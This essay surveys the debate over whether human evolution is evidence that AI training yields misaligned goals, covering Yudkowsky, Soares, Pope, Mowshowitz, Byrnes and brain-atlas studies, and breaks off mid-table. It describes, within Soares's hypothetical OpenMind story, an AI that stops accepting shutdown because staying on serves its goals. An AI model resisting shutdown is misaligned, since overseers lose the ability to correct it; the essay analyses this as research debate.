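# How defenders of the evolution analogy for AI misalignment answer its critics

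## The evolution analogy and the main objection to it

The evolution analogy uses human beings as evidence about artificial intelligence (AI). Natural selection shaped the human brain by favoring genes that spread, yet people want food, love, art and much else, and hardly anyone sets out to spread their genes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, warn that a company may likewise reward an AI for one goal in training and get a system that pursues others, an outcome called inner misalignment. Critics, above all the AI researcher Quintin Pope, reply that evolution works too differently from AI training to be evidence about it.

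### Selection, training and proxy goals

Natural selection needs only organisms that differ in ways their offspring inherit. If a difference leads organisms to leave more offspring, it becomes more common in the next generation. The measure of success is inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Relatives count because they carry copies of the same genes, and biologists weight them by relatedness, which is one half for a full sibling. Selection favors helping a relative when *br* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the relative, *r* the relatedness and *c* the cost to the helper. A bird that gives up one chick of its own so that its full sister can raise three more meets this condition, since half of three is more than one. According to *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026), organisms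 therefore look *as if* someone had designed them to maximize their fitness. Nothing in the process requires an organism to know or care about its fitness.

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI. A neural network is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers run the network on examples, measure its error as a single number (the loss), and work out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the loss. They adjust every parameter slightly in that direction and repeat. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

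Natural selection and gradient descent are both outer optimizers, meaning processes that shape a mind from outside. In both, what the mind wants affects its score only through what it does.

Contraception shows the gap between what evolution selected for and what people want. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky pointed out that no human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. Brains, however, had been learning from reward since long before humans existed. An animal that cannot foresee offspring can still enjoy mating, and as long as mating reliably led to offspring, the enjoyment was enough. Sex was a proxy goal, meaning something wanted for its own sake that went along with the training target during training. When humans became able to reason about distant consequences, they used that ability to get what they already enjoyed. Sex is pleasurable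 whether or not it can produce a child, so even people who understand what it does for their genes use contraception.

Yudkowsky thought that people who want fitness directly were possible in principle, and that selection did not produce them mainly because evolution is crude. It cannot rewrite a whole design at once, and adding a reasoner that pursued the old rewards was a much smaller change than starting over. That explanation alone gives little reason to worry about AI, because AI designers can start over whenever they like. A warning about AI needs a reason that also applies to gradient descent.

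### The argument of 2022

Yudkowsky made the analogy in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be lethal. He argues that training a system hard on an exact target does not give it an internal representation of that target, much less make it pursue the target in new surroundings. His evidence is human evolution, the only case on record in which an outer optimizer produced a general intelligence.

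The explanation depends on a difference between beliefs and goals. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which raise the loss, and gradient descent corrects the belief. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is that reality "hits back". It works in any field because there is roughly one right answer about what the world is like. But a goal can recommend the intended action in every training case and a different action elsewhere. A system with such a goal earns the same score as one with the intended goal, so gradient descent has nothing to correct. Similarly, insofar as wanting sex and wanting descendants led to the same behavior before contraception, selection could not favor one desire over the other.

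Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, compares good abilities to a well that systems slide into. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so systems with different starting points end up with similar abilities. But this leaves open what a system uses its abilities for, and nothing similar pulls it toward the goals its developers had in mind. Steven Byrnes, who has his own objections to the analogy, explains this asymmetry in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). The scientific method works in 21st-century biotechnology just as it did in 17th-century physics because people in both fields can test their ideas against the world, but there is no comparable test of which goals are good. He adds that humans themselves caused the change in their circumstances, for example by inventing hormonal birth control.

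Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that abilities generalize further than alignment, the match between what an AI pursues and what its makers intended. Their claim concerns out-of-distribution generalization, or how a trained system behaves in situations unlike those in its training. Soares predicts a "sharp left turn," his name for an event in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its alignment does not. This could happen without the AI rewriting its own code. He notes that humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Yudkowsky stresses that human behavior diverged from inclusive genetic fitness late, during a burst of technology that included contraception, when many of the conditions that had kept behavior in line with fitness failed together. It had not diverged when people took up farming, which he places some 40,000 years into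 a 50,000-year rise.

Soares tells a story about a fictional company, OpenMind, to show how this would look to the developers. The team trains its AI in many games and simulations to pursue objectives stated in plain English. It also trains the AI to let certain characters remove it from a game, to refrain from stripping the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. All of this works, so the team decides that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities grow rapidly. It keeps its trained habit of not fooling itself about bad situations, because accurate thinking is useful everywhere, but it stops accepting shutdown, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running.

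OpenMind's good results did not help predict what came later, and Soares accepts that the same holds for real AI results. He doesn't think a language model's skill with moral questions is much evidence either way. He says he would reconsider if a better technical understanding of intelligence undercut his picture, or if AI passed some telling thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He also admits that most of the advance warning he expects has already arrived, so people who are skeptical now will probably remain so until it is too late. This makes his prediction hard to test in time, so his argument relies heavily on the human example.

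Yudkowsky had already extended the claim beyond evolution, writing that one should expect the same dynamic from outer optimizers "on the order of both 'natural selection' and 'gradient descent'". He also predicted that readers would look for a difference that exempts gradient descent, such as its ability to put far more information into a network than selection can put into a genome. The 2022 argument therefore combines a general claim about what a training score can and cannot correct with one historical case offered as an instance of it, and the two can fail separately. Pope mainly criticizes the historical case.

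### Separate training runs

In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope argues that natural selection shaped people's values only indirectly, through genes. Genes set up a learning process and a reward function, the rule that scores behavior or thoughts and so drives learning. People then form their values by learning during their lifetimes. If we know a person's learning process, reward function and surroundings, Pope argues, facts about evolution don't help us predict that person's values. Gradient descent directly adjusts the network that does the thinking, so he considers a human growing up a better comparison for AI training. There are also billions of people to study, but only one evolution of the species. Pope put roughly 60% of the weight of evidence on human learning, 4% on evolution and 36% on everything else, though he later moved much of it to results from machine learning.

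Pope also thinks evolution had almost no chance of making humans value inclusive genetic fitness. Selection can only favor a trait that varies, and no ancestral human had the concept, so none could value it more than another did. He does not infer that inner alignment is easy. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them maximum reward but killed a relative, which means that humans are misaligned with their own reward function too. But the values they keep are familiar ones that developed from what they found rewarding. He says that if someone who loves dogs were given great power, dogs would very probably survive.

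The defenders mainly answer an essay published the following April, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023). It won one of two $50,000 first prizes in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, which received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. The prize prompted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz to publish a rebuttal, *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023).

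In the usual telling, humans were "trained" in the ancestral environment and then "deployed" into the modern one, where their behavior no longer served reproductive fitness. Pope says this misdescribes what happened. The brain of a woman who takes the pill today has been learning since birth in a world with pharmacies, not in the ancestral environment. Ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs of a similar learning system on different data, and we should expect such runs to produce different behavior. The worry about AI concerns a single trained system that meets new situations after its training, so the contrast between ancestral and modern people is not an example of it.

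This is a good objection to the analogy as people usually state it. But the reward function carries over between the two runs, because it comes from the genome, which has changed little. That reward function correlated with having children much better in one setting than in the other.

### Culture and the lost lifetimes

Pope attributes the sudden rise in human abilities to culture, which passes some of what each generation learns to the next. In most other animal species, each generation performs many billions of steps of learning, but that learning is lost when the generation dies, and only a slight shift in the balance of genes passes on.

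Pope estimates how much difference that change made. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. Each person then makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the lasting stock of culture, that leaves 120,000 updates, so culture would still be about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. The inputs are guesses, and the calculation counts one brain update as equal to one generation of selection (Pope thinks it probably counts for more). But the conclusion does not depend much on the exact inputs. If only one part in ten million were passed on, culture would still be over a hundred times faster.

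On this account, brains improved smoothly, and the leap came when culture removed a bottleneck. AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, whereas evolution in effect spread it over millions of short-lived learners, and most of what each one learned was lost when it died. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Developers train each new model from scratch, but each uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the old work would gain them comparatively little. Pope sees no untapped billionfold gain in AI training.

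Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff, a very rapid rise in AI abilities. AIs might speed up AI research or gather new training data for themselves. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human leap, and expects researchers to be able to run experiments along the way. To assess whether alignment would survive, he compared eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in ability and expected no catastrophic conflict between any pair. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers should still work after developers change how they balance model size against data. He was more worried about AIs refining their own training data, because feedback loops could move a system away from human values. These were forecasts, and he asked researchers to test them. Also, human researchers made every advance on his list, whereas Soares's prediction concerns an AI that outgrows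 its training by itself.

### Three conditions and a car maker

To get a sharp left turn for the reasons that humans had one, Pope argues, a developer would have to do all of the following:

1. Deliberately build an inner optimizer, a learning system inside the larger training process, whose own loss function makes no mention of human values. (The brain is evolution's inner optimizer, and its reward function makes no mention of inclusive genetic fitness.)
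2. Give that inner optimizer billions of times more optimization power than the outer one.
3. Let it run with no supervision, limits or intervention. (Evolution does not step in when a person is learning habits that will leave no descendants.)

He says no sane developer would do this, even one who cared only about ability. Researchers have tried training methods with an inner and an outer loop. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computing power on the inner loop, and later work removed almost all of that and got about the same performance.

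Pope illustrates the point with a story about engineers who want to build very reliable cars. None of their prototypes can yet carry as much as one strong human, and none has ever caught fire. Someone warns that more powerful versions will tend to explode, and cites an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes did. The engineers find that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and fit armed landmines in place of hubcaps. Other car makers can learn practically nothing from those explosions. Their cars may have a fire risk in the fuel tank, but the wreckage from EVO-Inc. would only mislead them about it. They might put armor between the driver and the wheels and do nothing about the tank.

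Pope draws a strict rule from this. If people understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and that mechanism is absent from AI development, then nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration. The rule is sound, but whether it applies here depends largely on whether he has found the whole mechanism. A landmine on a wheel fully explains why a car exploded. The billionfold disparity explains how *fast* human abilities grew, but it is much less clear that it explains why human goals diverged from fitness. Yudkowsky's explanation was that a score cannot separate two goals that lead to the same behavior in training, which requires neither a billionfold disparity nor an absent supervisor. If he is right, AI systems have the same fault. But defenders of the analogy still need to show this, and one disputed case from prehistory is not enough.

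The defenders draw on three kinds of evidence. Soares and Mowshowitz argue that the human case still bears on AI. Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional designer, who gives humans innate drives and a brain that learns, then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. How well that comparison fits AI depends on how the brain learns, a question for neuroscience. Yudkowsky and Soares concede real differences between natural selection and gradient descent but maintain the general claim about outer optimizers, for which the evidence comes from experiments on trained AI models.

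## Soares and Mowshowitz on whether the human case is evidence about AI

The human case can be a warning about AI only if people want something other than fitness. Soares met resistance on this point, so he wrote *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) to separate three claims he thought people were conflating. The mildest, which someone can accept while rejecting the others, is that humans do not optimize for inclusive genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. The second is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The third is that niceness is not a default, so we shouldn't expect AIs to leave humanity a significant share of the universe out of a spirit of cooperation.

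### Whether people want fitness

Soares tests the mild claim with a thought experiment. Human enjoyment of beauty presumably once served a purpose, such as getting people to settle in safe places with plenty of food. He imagines an offer to replace a person's enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that does the same job better by calculation. The offer includes just enough extra attractiveness to make up for any potential mates put off by the change. A person who wanted only fitness would accept. Soares would refuse, and he asks readers who would also refuse whether they were really thinking about their number of descendants. He then asks parents to imagine that their children will move from biology to silicon and no longer have genomes. He doubts that many would think this destroyed almost everything of value.

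In *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers* (2022), Shoshannah Tekofsky objected that the offer sounds bad because it involves brain surgery and takes away something that keeps people's moods steady. She proposed pills instead, and thought most people would take one that made healthy food delicious. She also expected most single people to accept a genie's offer of a perfect mate who would die in convulsions if exposed to fine art. But people have many reasons to want good health and a good partner. One commenter would have taken the food pill to lose weight, with no thought of children.

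Tekofsky withdrew her argument after readers replied. Their best point was that although some people plan their careers and marriages around having children, someone who wanted fitness above all would never stop looking for new ways to increase it. Even the fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm apparently spent none of their savings on surrogate mothers.

Sperm banks are a more ordinary example, since they pay donors rather than charging them. Martin Randall, commenting on Soares's essay, thought this less decisive than it looks, because the banks accept only 1–10% of applicants. Ben Pace suggested in the same discussion that many women could have 50 to 100 children by having other women carry their eggs. Hardly anyone tries to do this, and the mild claim easily holds despite Randall's objection.

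The claim about goodness needs more support. Soares argues that goals which agree in ordinary conditions often diverge in extreme ones, so an AI with the power to reshape the world would enlarge any mismatch between its goals and ours. Parental love correlated with fitness on the savanna, but a love that would survive the loss of the genome can lead people far from maximizing fitness. Alex Turner, another commenter, thought this argument proves too much. If he had a copy who differed only in valuing coffee at $40 a month, it would be odd to conclude that either of them would ruin the world for the other. But Turner's example adds one minor want to a full set of shared values, while Soares has in mind an AI that shares only some of our values. The human case does not show which of these an AI would resemble.

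Soares defends the claim about niceness separately in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), where he responds to people who hope that an AI trained among other agents will come to care about them, as humans did, because caring is useful. He argues that kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but a reputation for honesty could have done that too. Human kindness also has many particular features, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating cause offense, and these would probably differ in another mind. He suspects that people feel for others because they model them with the same machinery they use for themselves, and an AI might not work that way. Finally, an AI that examined its own values might discard its kindness as a crude tool for getting along. These reasons apply best to minds that learn kindness because it is useful, and less directly to language models, which, as Pope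 points out, learn by imitating people.

### Population, moths and genes

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues that alignment should be judged by reproductive success rather than by what people want, and that humans have been extraordinarily successful. By his count, there are about 8 billion people and between 100,000 and 300,000 chimpanzees. He adds that if intelligence tended to turn species away from reproduction, we should find the ruins of cities built by intelligent species that stopped having children, but we don't.

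A writer who goes by TekhneMakre replied that selection within a species raises a gene's share of the population and does not favor large numbers. In TekhneMakre's example, carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy of the gene makes every member reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. Gene A will spread through the whole species, even if the species then dies out, and gene B will disappear. Cannell answered that selection also works on groups and whole species, and that a gene that destroys its species fails in the end. TekhneMakre thought selection of that kind was too weak to have contributed much to the evolution of brains.

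The two continued their debate in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre argued that the size of the population is weak evidence of what people want. Technology gives people power, which is useful for almost any goal, and population growth came with it. What people do when they have power to spare is better evidence, and many rich countries now have birth rates below replacement.

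Both sides made concessions. TekhneMakre stopped calling humans misaligned with evolution, since evolution has no plans for the future that anyone could go against, and claimed instead that a process that selects very hard for one thing can produce a planner that pursues another. Cannell conceded that his comparison depends on large populations, in which individual oddities average out. He compared a single AI taking over the world to one medieval person gaining magical powers, and put the chance that the result would still be good for human fitness at only 50–90%. This is a large concession, because Soares's story is about one AI. Even with many AIs, averaging removes only the flaws that differ between them, and copies of one model would share the same flaws.

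Kaj Sotala doubts that evolution had a target. Fitness, he says, measures how strongly selection favors a trait. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and has a population of 100 moths, in which the gene variant for pale wings has a frequency of 60%. The breeder lets 80 mate, mostly the paler ones, and each contributes 100 sperm or eggs. On average, each copy of the pale variant leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. Those figures are the variants' fitnesses, but the breeder wanted pale moths and never thought about fitness. In nature, the favored trait keeps changing. Soot from English factories once made dark moths harder for birds to see, and cleaner air later reversed the advantage.

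On this view, people have mostly kept the desires that selection gave them, including the desire to have and raise children. Sotala denies that contraception broke a previously intact link between people's desires and reproduction, because foragers have long limited the size of their families, in some societies by infanticide. An AI trained steadily for one purpose might keep to it even better than humans have kept to theirs.

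The AI researcher Leo Gao replied that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, shifts in the same way. When the Go program AlphaGo trains against other versions of itself, a trick may win games early on and stop winning once its opponents learn to counter it. The favored tactics change, but the reward is always for winning. Similarly, selection favored whichever wing color helped moths survive and reproduce. Gao agreed that humans still have their old drives but said this was compatible with the warning, because old drives can have entirely new consequences. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are ancient, and in the twentieth century they led people to eradicate smallpox, which was unlike anything humans had done before.

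Sotala accepted that a trained goal may lead to unintended behavior if circumstances change enough, but he denied that human history gives strong reason to expect the behavior to become unrecognizable. That seems right, because the human case shows that behavior can change drastically, but not how often it will or whether the change will be for the worse.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a later essay, argues that people's indifference to their DNA shows nothing. Selection acts on heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them. An animal that kept several spare copies of its genome in every cell would have much more DNA but would be no fitter. Most people want a future with people like themselves in it, and the essay argues that this is the same as wanting to pass on their genes. This is a good objection to the thought experiment about silicon children, but it doesn't answer the point about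 sperm banks, because a donor's children inherit his traits as well as his DNA.

The essay adds that a genome could not make every adult, in every environment, want something as abstract as fitness. Evolution's failure to do so is therefore very weak evidence that developers will fail when they train the "brain" itself.

### Mowshowitz's reply to Pope

Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that AI would repeat the human leap only if developers intentionally built an inner optimizer, gave it a billionfold advantage over the outer optimizer and left it unsupervised. Mowshowitz thinks these conditions are too strict. An inner optimizer does what it does whether or not anyone intended to build it, and he suspects that GPT-4 already simulates goal-directed agents to predict what people will write. The inner optimizer needs to be better than the outer one at whatever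 matters, but not a billion times better. Supervision helps only if it works. Reproduction has always supervised culture in a sense, since it limited the size of groups that have few children, such as monastic orders. But now that culture changes much faster than generations turn over, he sees far more people in cultures that are bad at reproducing.

Pope answered that Mowshowitz had misread the list. He said it described what would produce a sharp left turn for the same reasons that humans had one, while Mowshowitz was describing ways to get inner misalignment in general. Pope is right about his own text. But his correction does little to weaken the argument of people who worry mainly about inner misalignment, because that argument never depended on AI and human misalignment having the same causes.

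Pope's point that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs does not reassure Mowshowitz either. He argues that if a mind's goals depend on the details of its training, they depend on things developers keep changing, since each new AI has greater abilities, new data and new methods. Pope found this baffling, because programmers choose the training, the training produces the goals, and he saw no other source for them. The two hardly disagree about where goals come from. Pope's point takes one example away from the defenders, but a separate argument is needed to give reason to expect that the next training run will go well.

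Mowshowitz and Pope do disagree about the speed of an AI takeoff. Mowshowitz thinks Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff are the same mechanisms that Pope credits for the human leap. He compares AIs that improve AI training to people working out how to teach other people, and AIs that seek out data to parents who prepare lessons for their children. If many copies of an AI could each do a researcher's job at machine speed, he sees no reason for the jump to be smaller than the human one. He expects the move to vast superintelligence to take a few years at most, compared with decades for the information age, centuries for industry and millennia for farming. Pope rated the resemblance to human culture as low for AI research and moderate for data gathering. He also pointed out that a sharp left turn requires both a fast takeoff and a failure of alignment. The comparison with culture supports Mowshowitz's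 view on speed, but it doesn't show what would happen to an AI's goals.

Mowshowitz mostly doesn't challenge Pope's history of culture, but Jan Kulveit calls it something between speculative and wrong in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023). Pope treats genes as the only link between generations of other animals, but Kulveit lists several more. The young imitate their parents, a mother's hormones affect her offspring before birth, and beavers inherit dams. In two areas of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, so they seem suited to imitation. If monkeys already had so much of the brain circuitry for imitation, it is suspicious that such a large gain was still available to humans.

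Kulveit suggests that culture became its own evolutionary process, in which ideas spread from brain to brain and competed, and that this process discovered things like fire, symbolic language and trade. He imagines a fantasy world in which repeating one exact string of 128 bits lets a human ancestor cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. The ancestors might have been able to pass the string on for ages before they had it. Progress would then come in a jump, without anyone widening a channel between generations. Cannell objected that without symbolic language, none of the animal channels could carry much general knowledge. Kulveit replied that symbolic language is the sort of invention that can arrive suddenly.

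His doubts matter because Pope's rule against citing evolution applies only if we understand the mechanism behind the human leap. But these doubts give Soares little support. Kulveit is also skeptical of drawing strong conclusions from human evolution, and he notes that evolution kept brains mostly aligned in every species except ours.

### How much one case can show

Bayes' rule makes the dispute over evidence exact. Let G be the hypothesis that some general feature of optimizers causes sharp left turns, in AI training as well as in evolution. Let E be the fact that humans had one. Then:

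P(G | E) = P(E | G) × P(G) / [P(E | G) × P(G) + P(E | not G) × P(not G)]

How much the human leap (E) should change belief in G depends on how much likelier E is if G is true than if G is false. In his answer to Mowshowitz, Pope reads Soares as holding that the leap was nearly certain if G is true and nearly impossible if G is false. In that case, the leap would almost prove G. Pope puts both probabilities at about 1, because he thinks culture would have produced the leap anyway. If he is right, the leap should not change how strongly people believe in G.

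Suppose instead that the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, and that someone starts out 20% confident in G. Their confidence rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%. With these illustrative numbers, the human case is some evidence for G but is far from settling the matter. Kulveit's doubts are a reason to hold a middle position like this, since someone unsure why the leap happened can hardly be sure that it would have happened without G.

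Mowshowitz argues for an update by imagining a different history, in which civilization takes millions of years to develop through slow, steady gains and people consciously devote themselves mostly to their genetic fitness. Anyone who saw that would surely worry less about AI. If one observation would lower our confidence in G, the opposite observation must raise it. With the numbers above, the imagined history would cut our confidence in G from 20% to about 6%.

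Pope replied that such a world is close to impossible. It would break nearly all his models of how optimizers gain abilities, and his conclusion would depend on what replaced them. Both men can be right, because the two histories can differ greatly in how strongly they bear on G. Suppose G starts with a probability of 20%, and the human leap had a probability of 99% if G is true and 98% if it is false. The imagined history would then lower the probability of G to 11%, but the actual history raises it only to 20.2%. Mowshowitz's argument shows that the actual history is some evidence for G, but not that it is enough to matter.

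His imagined world also differs from ours in both the pace of progress and what people want, and the evidence on the two could point in different directions. Pope thinks evolution could hardly have done better at shaping what people want. But James Payor, replying to Pope under Soares's essay, thinks gradient descent can't target values directly either, because no part of the network is labeled as its values. If Payor is right, AI training should produce proxy goals too, but this conclusion comes from how gradient descent works, and evolution only illustrates it.

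Humans show that strong selection for one thing can produce a general intelligence that pursues another, and even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this much. But a single case can't show how often this happens, and it counts for less once direct evidence is available. The essay points out that most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable place to start when guessing about the next war but an absurd way to estimate the toll of a war already under way. It allows that the evolution analogy may have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI in 2005, but says we now have much more direct evidence from trained AI systems. Soares would not replace the analogy with that evidence, because he expects results from before a sharp left turn to reveal little about what follows it.

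## Byrnes's replacement analogy from the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions about it, but he keeps the part of the warning that applies to learning systems in general. When CuriousApe11 asked in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023) why people compare the two processes, Byrnes replied that a system trained with a reward function will not necessarily aim to maximize that reward, or even know what the reward function is. He thinks evolution is a perfectly good example of this, though other examples would also work. For anything more specific, he looks at how a single brain learns over a lifetime.

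### Genome as code

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes defined the analogy he rejects by three ingredients:

1. There is an outer algorithm and an inner one. People write and run the outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, and it searches automatically for the inner algorithm, as natural selection searched for the human brain.
2. The outer algorithm is the lead designer. It does most of the work of settling how the inner algorithm operates, and the programmers have little idea what they have ended up with.
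3. The inner algorithm is the AI. It can think without the outer algorithm running, just as a person can answer a hard question without first raising several generations of descendants.

Byrnes doubts that anyone will build AGI with all three ingredients, though he finds two of them plausible. The second is missing if people design the learning algorithm and use automated search only to tune a few settings, and the third is missing if an AI has to keep learning in order to think, as a person does.

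Byrnes's main reason is practical. Automated search is good at producing programs that run quickly and are too complicated for people to write. For example, a program that recognizes trucks in photographs can run thousands of times a second and has to cope with trucks of every shape and color. Search is less suited to learning algorithms, because running one can take weeks on a supercomputer, and testing millions of candidates would take an enormous amount of computing time. Learning algorithms also rest on principles simple enough for people to work out, and Byrnes points out that people invented all the well-known ones.

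In Byrnes's replacement analogy, the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, within-lifetime learning to training, and an adult's thinking and behavior to the trained model. In a program that learns to play Pac-Man, for example, the code contains a learning algorithm and a reward rule, but the program acquires its skill through training. Evolution has no essential role in this analogy and at most resembles the automated search that some developers use to tune their settings.

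### From genes to a taste for ice cream

The replacement analogy depends on how much of a mind comes from learning. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), part of a series on brain-like AI, Byrnes proposes that over 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts out producing random output that is useless to the baby. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem. Genes supply their learning rules and large-scale wiring, so they are not blank slates, but like a new flash drive, they start with no stored content.

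The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It works from birth, runs many reflexes and supplies the reward function. In *Two subsystems* (2026), the next part of the series, Byrnes uses the Steering Subsystem to explain why squirrels and people learn such different things even though they have similar kinds of cortex. In his deliberately simplified version, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a person's rewards gaining status.

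A taste for sweet food shows how the two subsystems work together. Genes direct the growth of sugar detectors on the tongue and of brainstem circuits that respond to them. When a child first eats ice cream, the tongue sends signals to the gustatory cortex, in the Learning Subsystem, which learns to recognize the flavor. It also sends signals to the gustatory nucleus of the medulla, in the brainstem, where inborn circuits respond to the sweetness with a reward signal that depends partly on how hungry the child is.

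That signal changes what the child wants. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, by a researcher who supports Byrnes's theory, describes circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. Once a Thought Assessor predicts reward whenever the child's concept of ice cream is active, the thought of ice cream becomes attractive, and so does a plan to get some. The genes specified only a response to sugar, and the desire for ice cream came from eating it.

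Genes could not have attached the reward directly to the concept of ice cream. *Two subsystems* explains why, using mice as an example. Mice have an inborn circuit that makes them run when it detects a dark shape growing larger overhead, which often means that a bird is diving. Byrnes argues that this detector has to be outside the visual cortex. The cortex may learn to recognize the same shape, but genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent it, so they cannot wire those neurons to the muscles.

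The same problem applies to the concept of having many descendants, which some people never acquire. Pope points out that no ancestral human had the concept. Byrnes's argument goes further, because it would hold even if all ancestral humans had learned the concept in childhood.

AI developers have a similar problem, because they cannot write "cure Alzheimer's disease" into the motives of a network that has not yet learned what a disease is. But unlike natural selection, they can inspect the network once it has learned. Byrnes thinks this is of limited help, because there may be millions of learned concepts to examine, and they will keep changing if the AI keeps learning.

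### The evidence from neuroscience

If Byrnes is right, the Steering Subsystem should need many specialized kinds of neuron, because each drive and reflex has its own job. The Learning Subsystem could work with fewer kinds, repeated many times. Two atlases of the mouse brain broadly fit this prediction. For *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (2023), Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues measured which genes were active in individual cell nuclei from 92 locations in the brains of 55 mice. They sorted 4,388,420 nuclei into 4,998 clusters of similar cells, 97% of them neurons. They then located 1,937 of the clusters in thin slices of one mouse's brain and counted how many cell types made up 95% of the mapped points in each structure. The midbrain was the most diverse, followed by the hypothalamus, pons and medulla, all of which Byrnes places in the Steering Subsystem.

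For the second atlas, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) sorted about 4 million cells into 5,322 clusters. They too found the most clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. The cortex, broadly defined, had an intermediate number, although it is 4 to 15 times larger than the other major structures.

Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who both worked on the first atlas, later interpreted these results in Byrnes's terms. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), they propose that the number of cell types in a region grows roughly as *N*^*a*, where *N* is its number of neurons. The exponent *a* is below 1 in the Learning Subsystem, where doubling the neurons less than doubles the cell types, and above 1 in the Steering Subsystem, where it more than doubles them. Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring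 the idea and thank him for help with the writing, so their agreement is not independent support.

The atlases are weaker evidence than the totals suggest. Yao and colleagues also found that clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain are more alike than those in the cortex, and that individual cortical areas contain more clusters than many small structures deep in the brain. They suggest a different explanation for the totals, that the deeper regions handle survival, are older and have changed less during evolution. Totals also depend on the study. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* describes how the number of proposed types in one family of cortical neurons doubled or tripled from one study to the next. Even a perfect count of cell types would not show whether the cortex does anything useful before it learns.

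Newborns offer a more direct test, because on Byrnes's theory any useful behavior that a baby has not learned must come from the Steering Subsystem. But even a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn. Researchers have also argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, or whether they stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and music as well.

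In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes admits he isn't sure how many neuroscientists agree with him, since few of them ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a likely ally. He expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think the mind has inborn modules for particular kinds of thinking. Byrnes is convinced mostly because he keeps finding satisfying explanations when he assumes his theory is true, which is a weak reason for anyone else to accept it. Even the supportive essay in Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

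This dispute affects the original analogy because, if the cortex contains many inborn concepts, natural selection did much more to design minds and looks more like gradient descent than Byrnes allows. In his reply to CuriousApe11, Byrnes places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to Pinker's school and thinks this explains some of their disagreements with him.

### The story of Ev

Byrnes turns his replacement analogy into a warning with a story in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. In the story, a demigod named Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants each of them to have roughly the highest inclusive genetic fitness possible, given how everyone else behaves. She designs a brain that can learn about the world, then adds innate drives, such as pain to prevent injuries and a liking for sweetness so that people eat sugary food. She tries out groups of humans in Africa, adjusts the design until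 they do well, and leaves. She comes back in 2025 to check on them.

Much of what she finds surprises her. Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter in the sky. Others dislike the drives she gave them and take Ozempic to suppress their hunger. She gave people a liking for novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, but they now also explore imaginary worlds in video games. People in her African trials behaved as if they wanted fitness, though none of them explicitly did. The lack of that desire began to matter much more once people could remake their surroundings.

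Each part of the story has a counterpart in AI development:

| In the story | In AI development |
|---|---|
| Ev designs the drives and the learning algorithm | Programmers design the reward function and the learning algorithm |
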